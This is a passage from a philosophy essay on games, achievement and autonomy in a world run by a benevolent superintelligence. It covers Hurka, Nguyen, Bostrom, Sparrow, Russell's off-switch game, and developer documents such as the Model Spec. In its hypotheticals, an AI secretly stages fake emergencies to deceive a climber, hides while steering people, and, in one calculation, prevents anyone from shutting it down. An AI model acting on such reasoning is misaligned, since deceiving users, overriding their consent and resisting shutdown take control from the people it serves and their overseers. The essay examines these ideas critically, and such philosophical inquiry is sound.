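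The numbers are only illustrative, and Hurka adds that variety and precision should also count. He admits that the model leaves out brute strength. Boxers need a lot of it, and in a way so do competitors in a pie-eating contest, but he doesn't settle why people admire the boxers more. Bradford's account, which measures difficulty by effort, can explain the boxers' achievement but may have to credit the pie-eaters as well.

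Hurka argues that players who love a game for its difficulty gain a further good, because loving a good thing for what makes it good is also good. A professional who plays golf only for the money misses this further good, and so does the farmer, although his harvest is difficult and feeds his family.

### Wanting to win for the sake of playing

Other philosophers think Hurka has identified the wrong good. In *Games*, Nguyen (2020) distinguishes achievement play, in which people play for the sake of winning, from striving play, in which they try to win for the sake of the struggle. For example, he and his spouse took up racquetball to keep fit. He tried his hardest to win each match, but says he would have turned down free lessons, because the matches would stop being fun if either player got much better than the other.

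A striving player has to care about winning during the game and be able to stop caring afterwards. Nguyen illustrates this with a friend's ten-year-old son, who was beating his father at Monopoly and enjoyed it so much that he kept slipping his father extra money to prolong the game. The boy wanted the struggle, but he had stopped trying to finish it. In other games, such as Twister, the best part is losing. Twister is funniest when everyone falls over, but only if they were trying to stay up.

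Nguyen objects to Hurka's theory because difficulty is common outside games. Curing cancer is both difficult and useful, so the theory makes games look like a poor use of time until all the useful work is done. He thinks games can offer something rarer, the experience of a task that just fits one's abilities. A climber may remember for years how she shifted her weight to get past a delicate sequence of holds. Most everyday tasks are too hard or too dull to feel like that, but a game designer can adjust the obstacles to suit the player.

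In a symposium on Nguyen's book, Hurka accepts that games provide such experiences but doubts that they explain as much of the value of games as difficulty does. Nguyen replies in *Defending Games* that games can have several kinds of value, including achievement, beauty and fitness, as long as the value comes from struggling against obstacles. Tasioulas argues in his half of *Games and the Good* that the main good in games is play itself. Ober and Tasioulas point out in *Work, Play, Reality* (2024) that factory workers who kick a ball about at lunchtime are mostly having fun, and that athletic achievement has little to do with it.

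*Games and the Good Life* defends a view that includes both play and achievement, which seems right. Unless a game of chess ends in a draw, someone almost always loses, so a utopia of games would be disappointing if only winning counted. But the pleasure of a casual game of football can't show that games replace achievement, because achievement requires succeeding at something difficult.

### The climber and the helicopter

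Suppose a helicopter could put Elif on the summit in ten minutes. If she were only going up to repair a weather station, this would make her climb pointless. But she wants to climb the mountain herself, just as someone might want to run a marathon, so taking the helicopter wouldn't achieve her goal.

A second worry is that the result of Elif's climb is worthless. Aristotle thought that when an activity aims at something beyond itself, the product is better than the activity. Standing on a mountain is worth very little, so on his view climbing one would be worth little too. Hurka replies that an activity can need a goal without getting its value from that goal. Elif has to aim for the summit, but the climb is good because of how she gets there. Hurka finds the same idea in Marx, who expected people to keep working for the sake of the work once nobody needed the products.

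Tasioulas disagrees, defining achievement in *Work and Play in the Shadow of AI* (Tasioulas, 2024) as meeting difficult challenges "for a worthwhile end". If a summit isn't a worthwhile end, Elif has achieved nothing by reaching it. That is hard to believe, given that Elif has just crossed a glacier. It is more plausible that a worthwhile end makes an achievement greater, as Hurka accepts.

Elif may also seem to have nothing at stake, either because nobody else needs her to succeed or because an AI would rescue her if she fell. Nobody else does need her to succeed, and that matters a good deal. Removing the danger takes away a chance to be brave, but she can still achieve something as long as she is able to fail, just as chess players achieve things without risking their lives.

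Some people would want the danger anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* highlights Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones without rescue machines, and asks what should happen when a climber lying in a crevasse there changes her mind. If the AI lets her die, it holds her to an earlier choice she now rejects. It can't justify this by appealing to her achievement, because she has already failed to reach the top.

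The same review also raises the worry that weightlifting might not be much of a sport if a computer could predict from a lifter's genes and training exactly how much she could lift next year. It would be less exciting to watch, but she would still have to train for a year and lift the weight, so a correct prediction wouldn't make it any less her achievement.

### Who keeps it difficult?

Elif chose her difficulty, but other people can also keep things difficult for her. Whether the difficulty is her choice or theirs matters more for her autonomy than for her achievement.

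A climbing club might record ascents on foot but not trips to the summit by helicopter, even though both are legal. The club brings climbers together with people who understand what they have done, which is hard for climbers to arrange on their own. Members remain free as long as they can resign and fly up instead. If a town banned the helicopter, however, it would also deprive an old man who only wants to see the view.

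Suppose that an AI grounds every helicopter and explains that it wants people to have the achievement of climbing. Those who reach the top have achieved as much as Elif, just as Ines achieved something when her parents made her practise. But people who would rather fly are no longer playing a game, and the AI has taken away their choice for their own good. They can at least argue with it, because they know what it has done.

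Cordasco and Véliz consider a much larger version of this policy. They ask whether shielding humanity from AI, or from any technology that would put everyone out of work, would preserve people's ability to find self-esteem and purpose in their jobs. Hurka's farmer illustrates one difficulty with such a policy. Suppose he harvests by hand because a guardian keeps the machine locked in a barn. His family would go hungry if he stopped, so his work meets a real need. But the need persists because the guardian withholds the machine, and if the farmer hurts his back, his children will go hungry for the sake of his sense of purpose.

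A guardian could also stage difficulties in secret. Suppose the AI thinks Elif's life has become too easy, and consider three things it might do:

- It breaks the cable car she meant to take, so that she has to climb. The climb is as much her achievement as if the cable car had broken by itself.
- It steadies every loose rock and quietly corrects her route, so that she can't fail. She works hard, but the AI has made sure of the result, and she has achieved much less than she thinks.
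- It tells her that people in a hut at the summit are dying and that only a climber can bring them medicine. She gets there with the medicine, but the patients are actors. She has climbed the mountain and saved nobody.

On Hurka's scoring, saving the patients would have been an eighth goal, with the other seven as means to it. It would have earned 8 points, raising her total from 17 to 25. Because there were no patients, her total stays at 17, although she goes home believing it is 25.

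If Elif later learns the truth, that doesn't change what she achieved. She climbed the mountain but saved no one. Like the deceived businessman, she was missing something before she knew it. The discovery could still hurt her by spoiling her memory of the day and making her distrust the AI. It could also damage later achievements. Hurka defines achievement as reaching a goal with a justified belief that one would reach it. Once Elif knows the AI invents emergencies, she has less reason to believe in the next one, so even if she really saves someone, she may have to treat her success partly as luck.

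It also matters when she finds out about the actors. If she is still on the ridge, she may see no reason to go on, and she would then lose the 7 points for the summit as well.

| Who keeps it difficult | Example | Does Elif achieve something? | Is her autonomy intact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elif | she turns down the helicopter | yes | yes |
| A community | a club records only ascents on foot | yes | yes, if she can leave the club |
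| A guardian, openly | the AI grounds all helicopters | yes | less so, but she can object |
| A guardian, secretly | the AI breaks the cable car or invents patients | the climb, if she could have failed, but no rescue | no, unless she asked for it |

The exception in the last row covers ordinary pleasures such as treasure hunts, whose players know that someone has hidden the clues. Astral Codex Ten imagines an extreme version, in which someone bored with utopia lives for a century as Napoleon, with little or no memory of any other life. This could be more than Nozick's machine if the outcome of each battle depends on his own decisions, because he would be winning or losing a very elaborate game. But if the soldiers are only simulations, he has not conquered Europe. While he is inside, he also can't know that he agreed to this or decide to leave. The justification would have to rest on the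 consent he gave beforehand, which may not be enough for a hundred years.

### Danaher's games and Bostrom's purposes

Danaher would welcome a life made up largely of games, along with family and friends (*In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, 2019). He thinks paid work is bad for most people and getting worse, and that people should leave science and the relief of suffering to machines that do them better. He adds to Suits's definition that a game must be trivial, meaning that it serves no higher purpose and people know this.

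His main argument is that craftsmen could concentrate on doing their work well if they didn't have to sell it. A carpenter who makes tables by hand is already close to playing a game, since factories make them more efficiently, but he has to sell his tables and may cut corners to do so. The argument is persuasive about the pressure to sell but less so about usefulness. A table is good partly because a family can eat at it for forty years, so a carpenter who doesn't care whether anyone uses his tables has lost one standard for judging his work.

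Danaher also argues that games would leave people more independent, because they would no longer be subject to the demands of employers and markets. But Nguyen says that game designers choose the player's goals and abilities as well as the obstacles, so if one AI designed most of the games, it would decide what most people cared about for much of the day. The University of Utah's *A Philosopher and Fly Fisherman's Take on Games* (2026) describes Nguyen's concern that games turn toxic when people lose sight of everything except the final goal, and that many institutions now use our love of games for their own ends. People would have some protection if they could design games themselves and could stop caring about the score when a game ends.

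Bostrom starts from an idea much like Suits's. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he says that people in a world without practical needs could create "artificial purpose" by adopting arbitrary goals, as golfers do. The goal itself would have to include limits on the permitted means, since otherwise they could just ask an AI to achieve it.

Unlike Danaher, Bostrom then looks for purposes that people don't have to make up for themselves. Suppose you care about your friend getting what he wants, and he wants you to do something yourself. No machine can do it for you, so you have a real reason to make the effort. Bostrom admits that the bare example is "a bit hokey". Astral Codex Ten calls this kind of solution a little gimmicky and describes a version in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest.

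The pledge is a bad way to give someone a purpose. If Elif's friend makes himself miserable until she reaches the summit, she has a reason to climb, but she has a better reason to tell him to stop. Spencer Greenberg, host of the Clearer Thinking podcast, offers a more convincing case. A couple who ask you to speak at their wedding may be disappointed if an AI writes the speech, however good it is. They want to hear from you because you are their friend, not because they want to give you something to do. For a shy man, giving the speech can also be difficult, so he can achieve something that other people really wanted from him.

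Bostrom thinks much of the purpose left in utopia would come from ties like these, including traditions that die out unless people keep them up themselves. He compares such reasons to stars, which are always there but visible only after sunset. People busy earning a living may indeed overlook them. But acting on most of these reasons takes sincerity more than skill. Fasting on a holy day can be hard, but it doesn't replace twenty years of medical research as an achievement.

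### Being needed

Games can therefore supply difficulty, skill and the love of both, but they mostly can't supply success that meets someone else's need. Hurka accepts this limit. He argues that political work that frees a nation is better in itself, as well as more useful, than winning an equally difficult chess tournament. Parfit's example is a man who spends his life trying to preserve Venice. If Venice survives because of him, even after his death, his life has gone better than if Venice had sunk. People in Suits's utopia could play at medicine by doing everything doctors do now, but nobody would get better because of them.

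How much a person would lose by giving up a job for a game depends on the job. A manager who wins customers for Coke from Pepsi does something complicated, but Hurka sees no value in people drinking one rather than the other, so chess could give her just as much achievement. A nurse who made the same exchange would lose some achievement. Ober and Tasioulas argue that for most people, proficiency at golf or chess can't satisfactorily replace what they get from working as a nurse, plumber, teacher or farmer. They add that work also brings friendship with colleagues and the self-esteem that comes from contributing to society. Games can provide plenty of friendship too, but a player's self-esteem would have to come from something other than that contribution.

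In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) examines the common reply that people can find the goods of work elsewhere, often in better activities. The reply is mostly right about difficulty and friendship, but it is much weaker about the good of being needed, because an AI that does everything better would meet people's needs outside work too.

*All Play and No Work?* (2025) rejects both Suits's and Danaher's utopias. It argues that AI would undermine the value of human research and art even if people kept doing them, and that people might also lose the skills. It concludes that this gives us some reason to slow AI down. The argument is stronger for research than for art, because some people care who paints their daughter's portrait, but people who want a cure don't care who finds it. Any delay would also lead to deaths, as in Farida's case.

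An essay in Life & Letters (2026) suggests that being first matters less than researchers may think. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think Fleming's life had gone any worse, because he was still the one who relieved so much suffering on Earth. But this is little comfort to a researcher whose AI has already cured everybody. Rediscovering penicillin as a game would be a fine achievement, but it would relieve no suffering.

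Hurka compares this loss to G. E. Moore's point that the best possible world would contain no compassion for real pain, because it would contain no pain. Hurka thinks a utopia of games could still be better on balance than any world in which people need each other's work. That is surely right for needs like food and medicine, but less clear for smaller ones. Suppose an old woman's gate is broken, and her grandson has promised to mend it on Sunday. An AI could mend it tonight while she sleeps, but if it asked her first, she might tell it to leave the gate for him.

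## Would a benevolent superintelligence leave people to run their lives?

An AI that asks an old woman before mending her gate leaves the decision to her. A superintelligence that cared only about how well people's lives went might not always ask, especially when the stakes were much higher. Philosophers have given governments many reasons to leave people alone, but several of those reasons depend on what governments are bad at.

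### Reasons that weaken with ability

Arneson points out that officials can only administer coarse-grained laws, such as one requiring people who walk in the woods during the hunting season to wear bright red. That law covers a careful walker who knows where the hunters are as well as one who has never thought about them. A superintelligence's greater ability would let it interfere more precisely, by giving the order only to the walker who needed it. It might also need to interfere less often, since it could warn the hunter not to shoot instead of giving the walker an order.

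Arneson adds that officials may be corrupt or incompetent, and that laws can have bad effects that are hard to foresee. A benevolent superintelligence would not take bribes and would foresee more. It could still make mistakes, particularly about how people would react to being looked after. For example, walkers might grow careless if they knew it would always warn the hunter.

Singling people out does harm of its own. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* quotes Arneson's remark that publicly sorting good choosers from bad ones makes the bad ones "feel badly about themselves" and weakens their sense of personal efficacy. He accepts that a government should sometimes avoid such sorting, even if its policies then fit individuals less well.

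Tailoring orders to individuals makes this problem worse. A law that requires everyone to wear red singles nobody out, but a walker who gets a personal order learns what the AI thinks of his judgement. The AI could keep the order from his neighbours, but he would still know. To spare him that, it would have to steer him secretly or go back to a rule for everyone.

Mill gave a further reason in *On Liberty*, where he wrote that "the most ordinary man or woman has means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's when it comes to their own feelings and circumstances. This is true of Lena compared with a ministry that knows her only from her tax returns. It might not be true compared with an AI that had talked to her every day for ten years and could predict her moods better than she could. The AI might also predict a decision she had yet to make. But if it acted on that prediction without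 asking her, she would lose the chance to decide, which is a loss of autonomy even if the AI knows more than she does.

These differences matter because a planner's failings protect people from interference. When Lena's pottery was failing, a move to medical research would have brought her 55 points of other goods and taken away 40 points' worth of autonomy. Those figures assumed that the planner had found the right job for her. Suppose that a government finds the right job only half the time, and that in a wrong job she would lose just as much autonomy and gain nothing. The expected gain is then 27.5 points, which is less than the 40 she would lose, so the government should leave her alone. A planner that gets more than about 73% of such choices right (40 ÷ 55) should assign her a job, even though her autonomy is worth as much as before.

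*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* objects that some of Arneson's reasons for restraint are "pragmatic expedients" when he needs principled limits. The objection is not very serious for governments, which will probably always interfere clumsily and so have practical reasons for restraint. It is much more serious for a superintelligence, because the value of autonomy would be almost its only reason not to interfere.

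### What if its list is wrong?

An AI might know everything else about people and still be wrong about what is good for them. Philosophers who list the components of wellbeing disagree even about whether to include autonomy. Doubt about what belongs on the list can make an AI either more or less inclined to leave people alone.

An AI that is unsure whether autonomy is good in itself will give it less weight than one that is certain it is. Suppose Lena's pottery is going well, and assigning her to research would bring 15 points of other goods but lose her 40 points if autonomy is good in itself. An AI that is only 30% confident that it is will expect a loss of 12 points, which is less than the 15 gained, and assign her the job. It will leave her alone only if its confidence is above 37.5%.

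Doubt about the whole list protects people better, because people who live in different ways produce evidence about which ways are good. Mill thought that, while people are imperfect, there should be "different experiments of living". If a superintelligence imposed one list on everyone, any mistake in it would affect everyone, and there might be nobody left living differently to reveal it.

That danger alone doesn't settle the matter. Suppose people who run their own lives each have a 30% chance of a bad life, and the AI's list has a 10% chance of being so wrong that everybody who lives by it has a bad life. An agent that wants as few bad lives as possible on average should impose the list. But people who run their own lives can learn from each other. If copying their luckier neighbours eventually cut their share of bad lives to 5%, they would do better without the AI, at least in the long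 run.

The AI could get the evidence it needs by leaving a few towns alone and comparing them with the rest, while most people still lived by its list. So the need for evidence is a reason to leave some people free, but not everyone.

A cautious AI could also limit itself to imposing what nearly every list supports. Feinberg, as Arneson describes him, thought that almost any plan of life requires what he called welfare interests, including continued life, health, mental sharpness, enough property and safety from attack. Mill imagined an opponent who wanted to ban only what people had "tried and condemned from the beginning of the world until now". Arneson suggests methamphetamine as something that even a society tolerant of recreational drugs might forbid. An AI that accepted these limits would have little hesitation about protecting people's health, but it would not make anyone take up mathematics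 or the cello.

In *Well-Being Policy* (2015), Dan Haybron and Valerie Tiberius defend pragmatic subjectivism, the view that governments should promote wellbeing according to people's own values, even if an objective theory of wellbeing turns out to be true. Values differ from passing preferences. A man may want another cigarette but value a long life with his daughter, so a policy that helps him stop smoking can follow his values.

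Part of the case for their view is that citizens disagree about what is good and governments have no special insight into it, but a superintelligence might have such insight. The rest concerns respect for people as authorities on their own lives, and it would apply just as strongly however wise the AI was. But an agent that aimed only at wellbeing would have no separate reason to show that respect unless its builders gave it one.

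### Proposals for a guardian

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers building an AI to do whatever is morally right and leaving it to work out what that is. This would spare its builders from having to choose a moral theory, but they might dislike the result. If the right thing to do is to create as much pleasure as possible, the AI might use everyone's atoms to make something that produces pleasure more efficiently. He therefore considers a gentler goal, in which the AI would choose the morally permissible action that humanity would want on reflection.

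The gentler goal of acting permissibly helps only if morality sometimes permits less than the best. If it does, the AI may let people go on running their lives badly. On a theory that always requires the best outcome, only the best action is permissible, so this goal requires the same action as the goal of doing what is best.

Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term "coherent extrapolated volition" for what humanity would want on reflection. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes his idea as a superintelligence trying to work out what people would want if they were wiser, better informed and less confused, and had longer to think. This is hypothetical consent on a very large scale. It protects people from an AI with alien values, but if they object to something their wiser selves would have accepted, their objection counts only as evidence of what they would want on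 reflection.

Yudkowsky later worried about help that people would accept. *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) discusses Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which enormously intelligent machines called Minds look after a rich and peaceful society. Humans can do almost anything they like, but the Minds have become the main characters. Yudkowsky thought humans would lose something by being overshadowed by such helpers, however kind. In related essays he suggested that an AI might do better to improve the rules of the world people live in than to manage their lives, and that its builders should try not to make it a person.

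In *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark describes a "protector god" that intervenes to help people, but only in ways that preserve their feeling of being in control of their destiny. It hides so well that many doubt it exists. To stay hidden, it has to allow some suffering it could prevent. Tegmark compares it to the British codebreakers of the Second World War, who did not act on everything they knew in case the Germans realized their code had been broken.

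A list theorist should be suspicious of the word "feeling". If the protector god mostly leaves the results of people's decisions alone, they really do control a good deal. If it secretly fixes the results, they are like Elif when the AI steadied every loose rock on her climb. Because it hides, people also can't tell it to stop.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell proposes machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. If people prefer to make their own decisions, such a machine has a reason to let them. Its uncertainty also gives it a reason to ask before acting, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues showed in a simple model called the off-switch game.

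Suppose the machine has found Lena a job that would be worth either +10 or −10 to her, judged by her own preferences. She would always refuse a bad job, but she would also refuse one good job in twenty.

- If the machine is 60% sure that the job is good, giving it to her without asking is worth 2 points on average and asking her is worth 5.7. It should ask.
- If the machine is 99% sure, giving it to her without asking is worth 9.8 points and asking her is worth 9.4. It should not ask.

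The machine's reason to ask her therefore disappears as it gets to know her. Her preference for making the decision herself can restore that reason, and in this case the preference need only be worth about 0.4 points. This is reassuring for people who care about deciding, as most do, but it doesn't protect someone who doesn't care, or who has stopped caring because a machine has changed what she wants.

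The proposals imply different things for Lena if her pottery is failing, research would be better for her, and she has said no.

| What the AI aims to do | What happens after Lena says no |
|---|---|
| Whatever is morally right | it overrules her if morality requires the best outcome, and leaves her alone if she has a right to refuse |
| What humanity would want, among permissible actions | it leaves her alone if that is permissible and humanity would want refusals to count |
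| What humanity would want on reflection | it leaves her alone if humanity would want refusals to count |
| Improve the background rules | it leaves her alone, but might make it easier for anyone to change careers |
| Protect people without their noticing | it may arrange a chance meeting with a researcher |
| Satisfy the preferences it has learned | it leaves her alone if she cares enough about deciding for herself |

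The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold argue that we should want machines to be ethically better than we are. People do terrible things to one another and to animals, so a powerful AI that shared our habits would be dangerous. Ethically better machines would probably discourage some things that people now take for granted, such as favouring their own tribe.

Price and Vold accept that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as it was when people lost the freedom to keep slaves or put children to work in factories. But they fear "a life in a well-curated moral zoo", where the machines are so good at limiting people's options that nobody notices. Their more immediate example is an AI that allocates a health service's resources, which would benefit patients and taxpayers but take away some of senior doctors' discretion.

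Most of these restrictions aren't paternalistic, because they protect other people. The doctor loses a little autonomy, but her patients may gain years of life, and on the additive model their gain easily outweighs her loss. Even Feinberg's right to personal sovereignty would not protect her, since it covers only what concerns herself. An AI could fully respect that right and still leave people with few decisions, because so much of what people do affects others.

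### A master who never gives orders

All these proposals concern what a powerful AI would decide. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that its power would be a problem whatever it decided. He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, which uses the example of a slave whose master is kind. If the master never gives an order, nobody interferes with the slave, but the slave does as he likes only because his master lets him. Pettit calls this domination, which exists wherever one party can interfere in another's choices without having to answer to that person's interests and opinions.

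A government can have great power over its citizens without dominating them, provided they can challenge its decisions and eventually remove it. Nobody could remove a superintelligence that outwitted every attempt. People would then be free only as long as it chose, and Sparrow compares them to pets with a kind owner.

Even if the AI were certain never to want to interfere, he would not be satisfied, because it could still interfere if it wanted to. He would prefer an AI that could not act against people's interests. But he doubts anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, and points out that fixing its aims permanently would also make any mistake in its idea of people's interests permanent. He thinks concern for freedom is a strong reason to stop research that might lead to superintelligence.

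Thomas Simpson raises a problem for Pettit's theory in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). Enough of your neighbours could always band together and overpower you, and no constitution can take that ability away. If the mere ability to interfere amounts to domination, nobody has ever been free. A republican might answer that your neighbours would have to organize themselves and that some of them would refuse, whereas a superintelligence wouldn't need anyone's cooperation. This reply makes domination a matter of degree, which seems right, but people living under a superintelligence would still be dominated to a very high degree.

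This is hard to count as a loss under a theory of wellbeing. Suppose we use Hooker's method to compare two versions of Lena's life, one in which people can shut the AI down and one in which they can't. The AI never interferes in either, and she makes the same pots, has the same friends and makes the same mistakes. On Hooker's definition of autonomy, she is equally autonomous in both, because she has the same options and her choices reflect the same considered values. The two lives also seem to contain the same amount of everything else on his list.

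The AI's power could have effects that do affect wellbeing. People who depend on someone's goodwill often flatter that person, try not to annoy them, and find it hard to make plans. If Lena makes only brown pots because she suspects that the AI dislikes blue ones, its power has reduced her autonomy even though it has done nothing. The AI could prevent this by convincing her that it doesn't mind blue pots, or by hiding. It would still dominate her just as much, but the domination would no longer reduce her wellbeing.

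A list theorist could add freedom from domination, or count having the final say, which Enoch calls sovereignty, as part of the good of autonomy. It would not matter that Lena's two lives feel the same, since the deceived businessman also lacked something without noticing. But this might make little difference to what the AI did. Suppose that being able to shut it down adds 5 points to each person's wellbeing, but that people would sometimes do so by mistake, and the diseases it then failed to prevent would lower each person's wellbeing by 20 points. An AI that maximized wellbeing would make sure that nobody could shut it down. Sparrow would object that this should not be the AI's decision.

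A theory of wellbeing also doesn't oblige people to build such an AI. They make that choice before it exists, when they still have the final say. They could decide that 15 points each is too small a gain to justify giving up that say permanently, particularly if they weren't sure the AI would have the right list.

### What developers ask of today's systems

Laukkonen and colleagues work at universities and companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that developers have focused on preventing harm, much as psychologists once focused on mental illness, and should also build systems that actively help people to flourish. They also warn that a system that pushed everyone towards a few values in the name of kindness would be paternalistic. Ivo's town is an example of what that could look like.

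Laukkonen and colleagues treat autonomy as one of the goods a system should promote, but mainly as a limit on interference. They draw on several theories of wellbeing, including objective-list theories, which recognize goods such as autonomy, relationships and accomplishments. They also hold that individuals and communities must be able to decide what a system should aim at. People may choose an AI that just follows instructions or one that helps them become better people. Laukkonen and colleagues contrast "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to help them live up to their own higher goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the goals. They compare a good system to a doctor or lawyer, who knows more than the client but leaves the final choice to her.

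The contrast between guiding people and overruling them is hardest to apply when they change their minds. Suppose a man authorizes an AI in March to keep him to his diet, and at a wedding in June he tells it to order him cake. The AI could describe a refusal as guidance, since he agreed to it earlier, but it would be overruling what he wants now. If he is to have the final choice, as a doctor's patient does, he must be able to withdraw his consent at the wedding.

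Laukkonen and colleagues also want many centres of oversight instead of one. If different communities ran their AIs on different values, a mistake in one set of values would not affect everyone, and people could see how others lived. This would also partly answer Sparrow's objection, but only while no single system could overpower the others.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the version of 29 October 2026, which rests on five values: human agency, care, honesty and transparency, minimizing harm, and faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves". The model is therefore meant to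 promote agency, as a list theorist would promote autonomy.

The limit on what a model may do comes from a different value, faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation of its approach. OpenAI wants models to use good judgement where their instructions run out, while remaining faithful to that intent and to human oversight. This doesn't give each person sovereignty over her own life, because OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

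Agency and faithfulness to a user's intent can conflict. If Hugo insists that the AI tell him what is wrong with his clock, telling him is faithful to his intent, but letting him find the fault might do more for his agency by making him a better clockmaker. Since OpenAI treats faithfulness as the foundation, its models should presumably tell him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version much like the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the added examples, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

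Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a document it calls a constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes this document as a detailed account of the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have, and notes that Claude may not always live up to it. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic discusses people who want help with something legal that endangers only themselves. It asks Claude to weigh their welfare against their autonomy, and generally to err on the side of autonomy. In such cases, then, autonomy counts heavily, as it does for Arneson, but a large enough danger could presumably outweigh it.

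A chatbot's leaning towards autonomy is easy to justify, because it may have talked with a person for only ten minutes and usually has only her side of the story. Mill's point that people know their own lives best still applies, so a developer can tell the chatbot to defer to people without deciding whether they have a right to deference or merely know more than it does. A developer would have to settle that question if the system knew Lena better than she knew herself.
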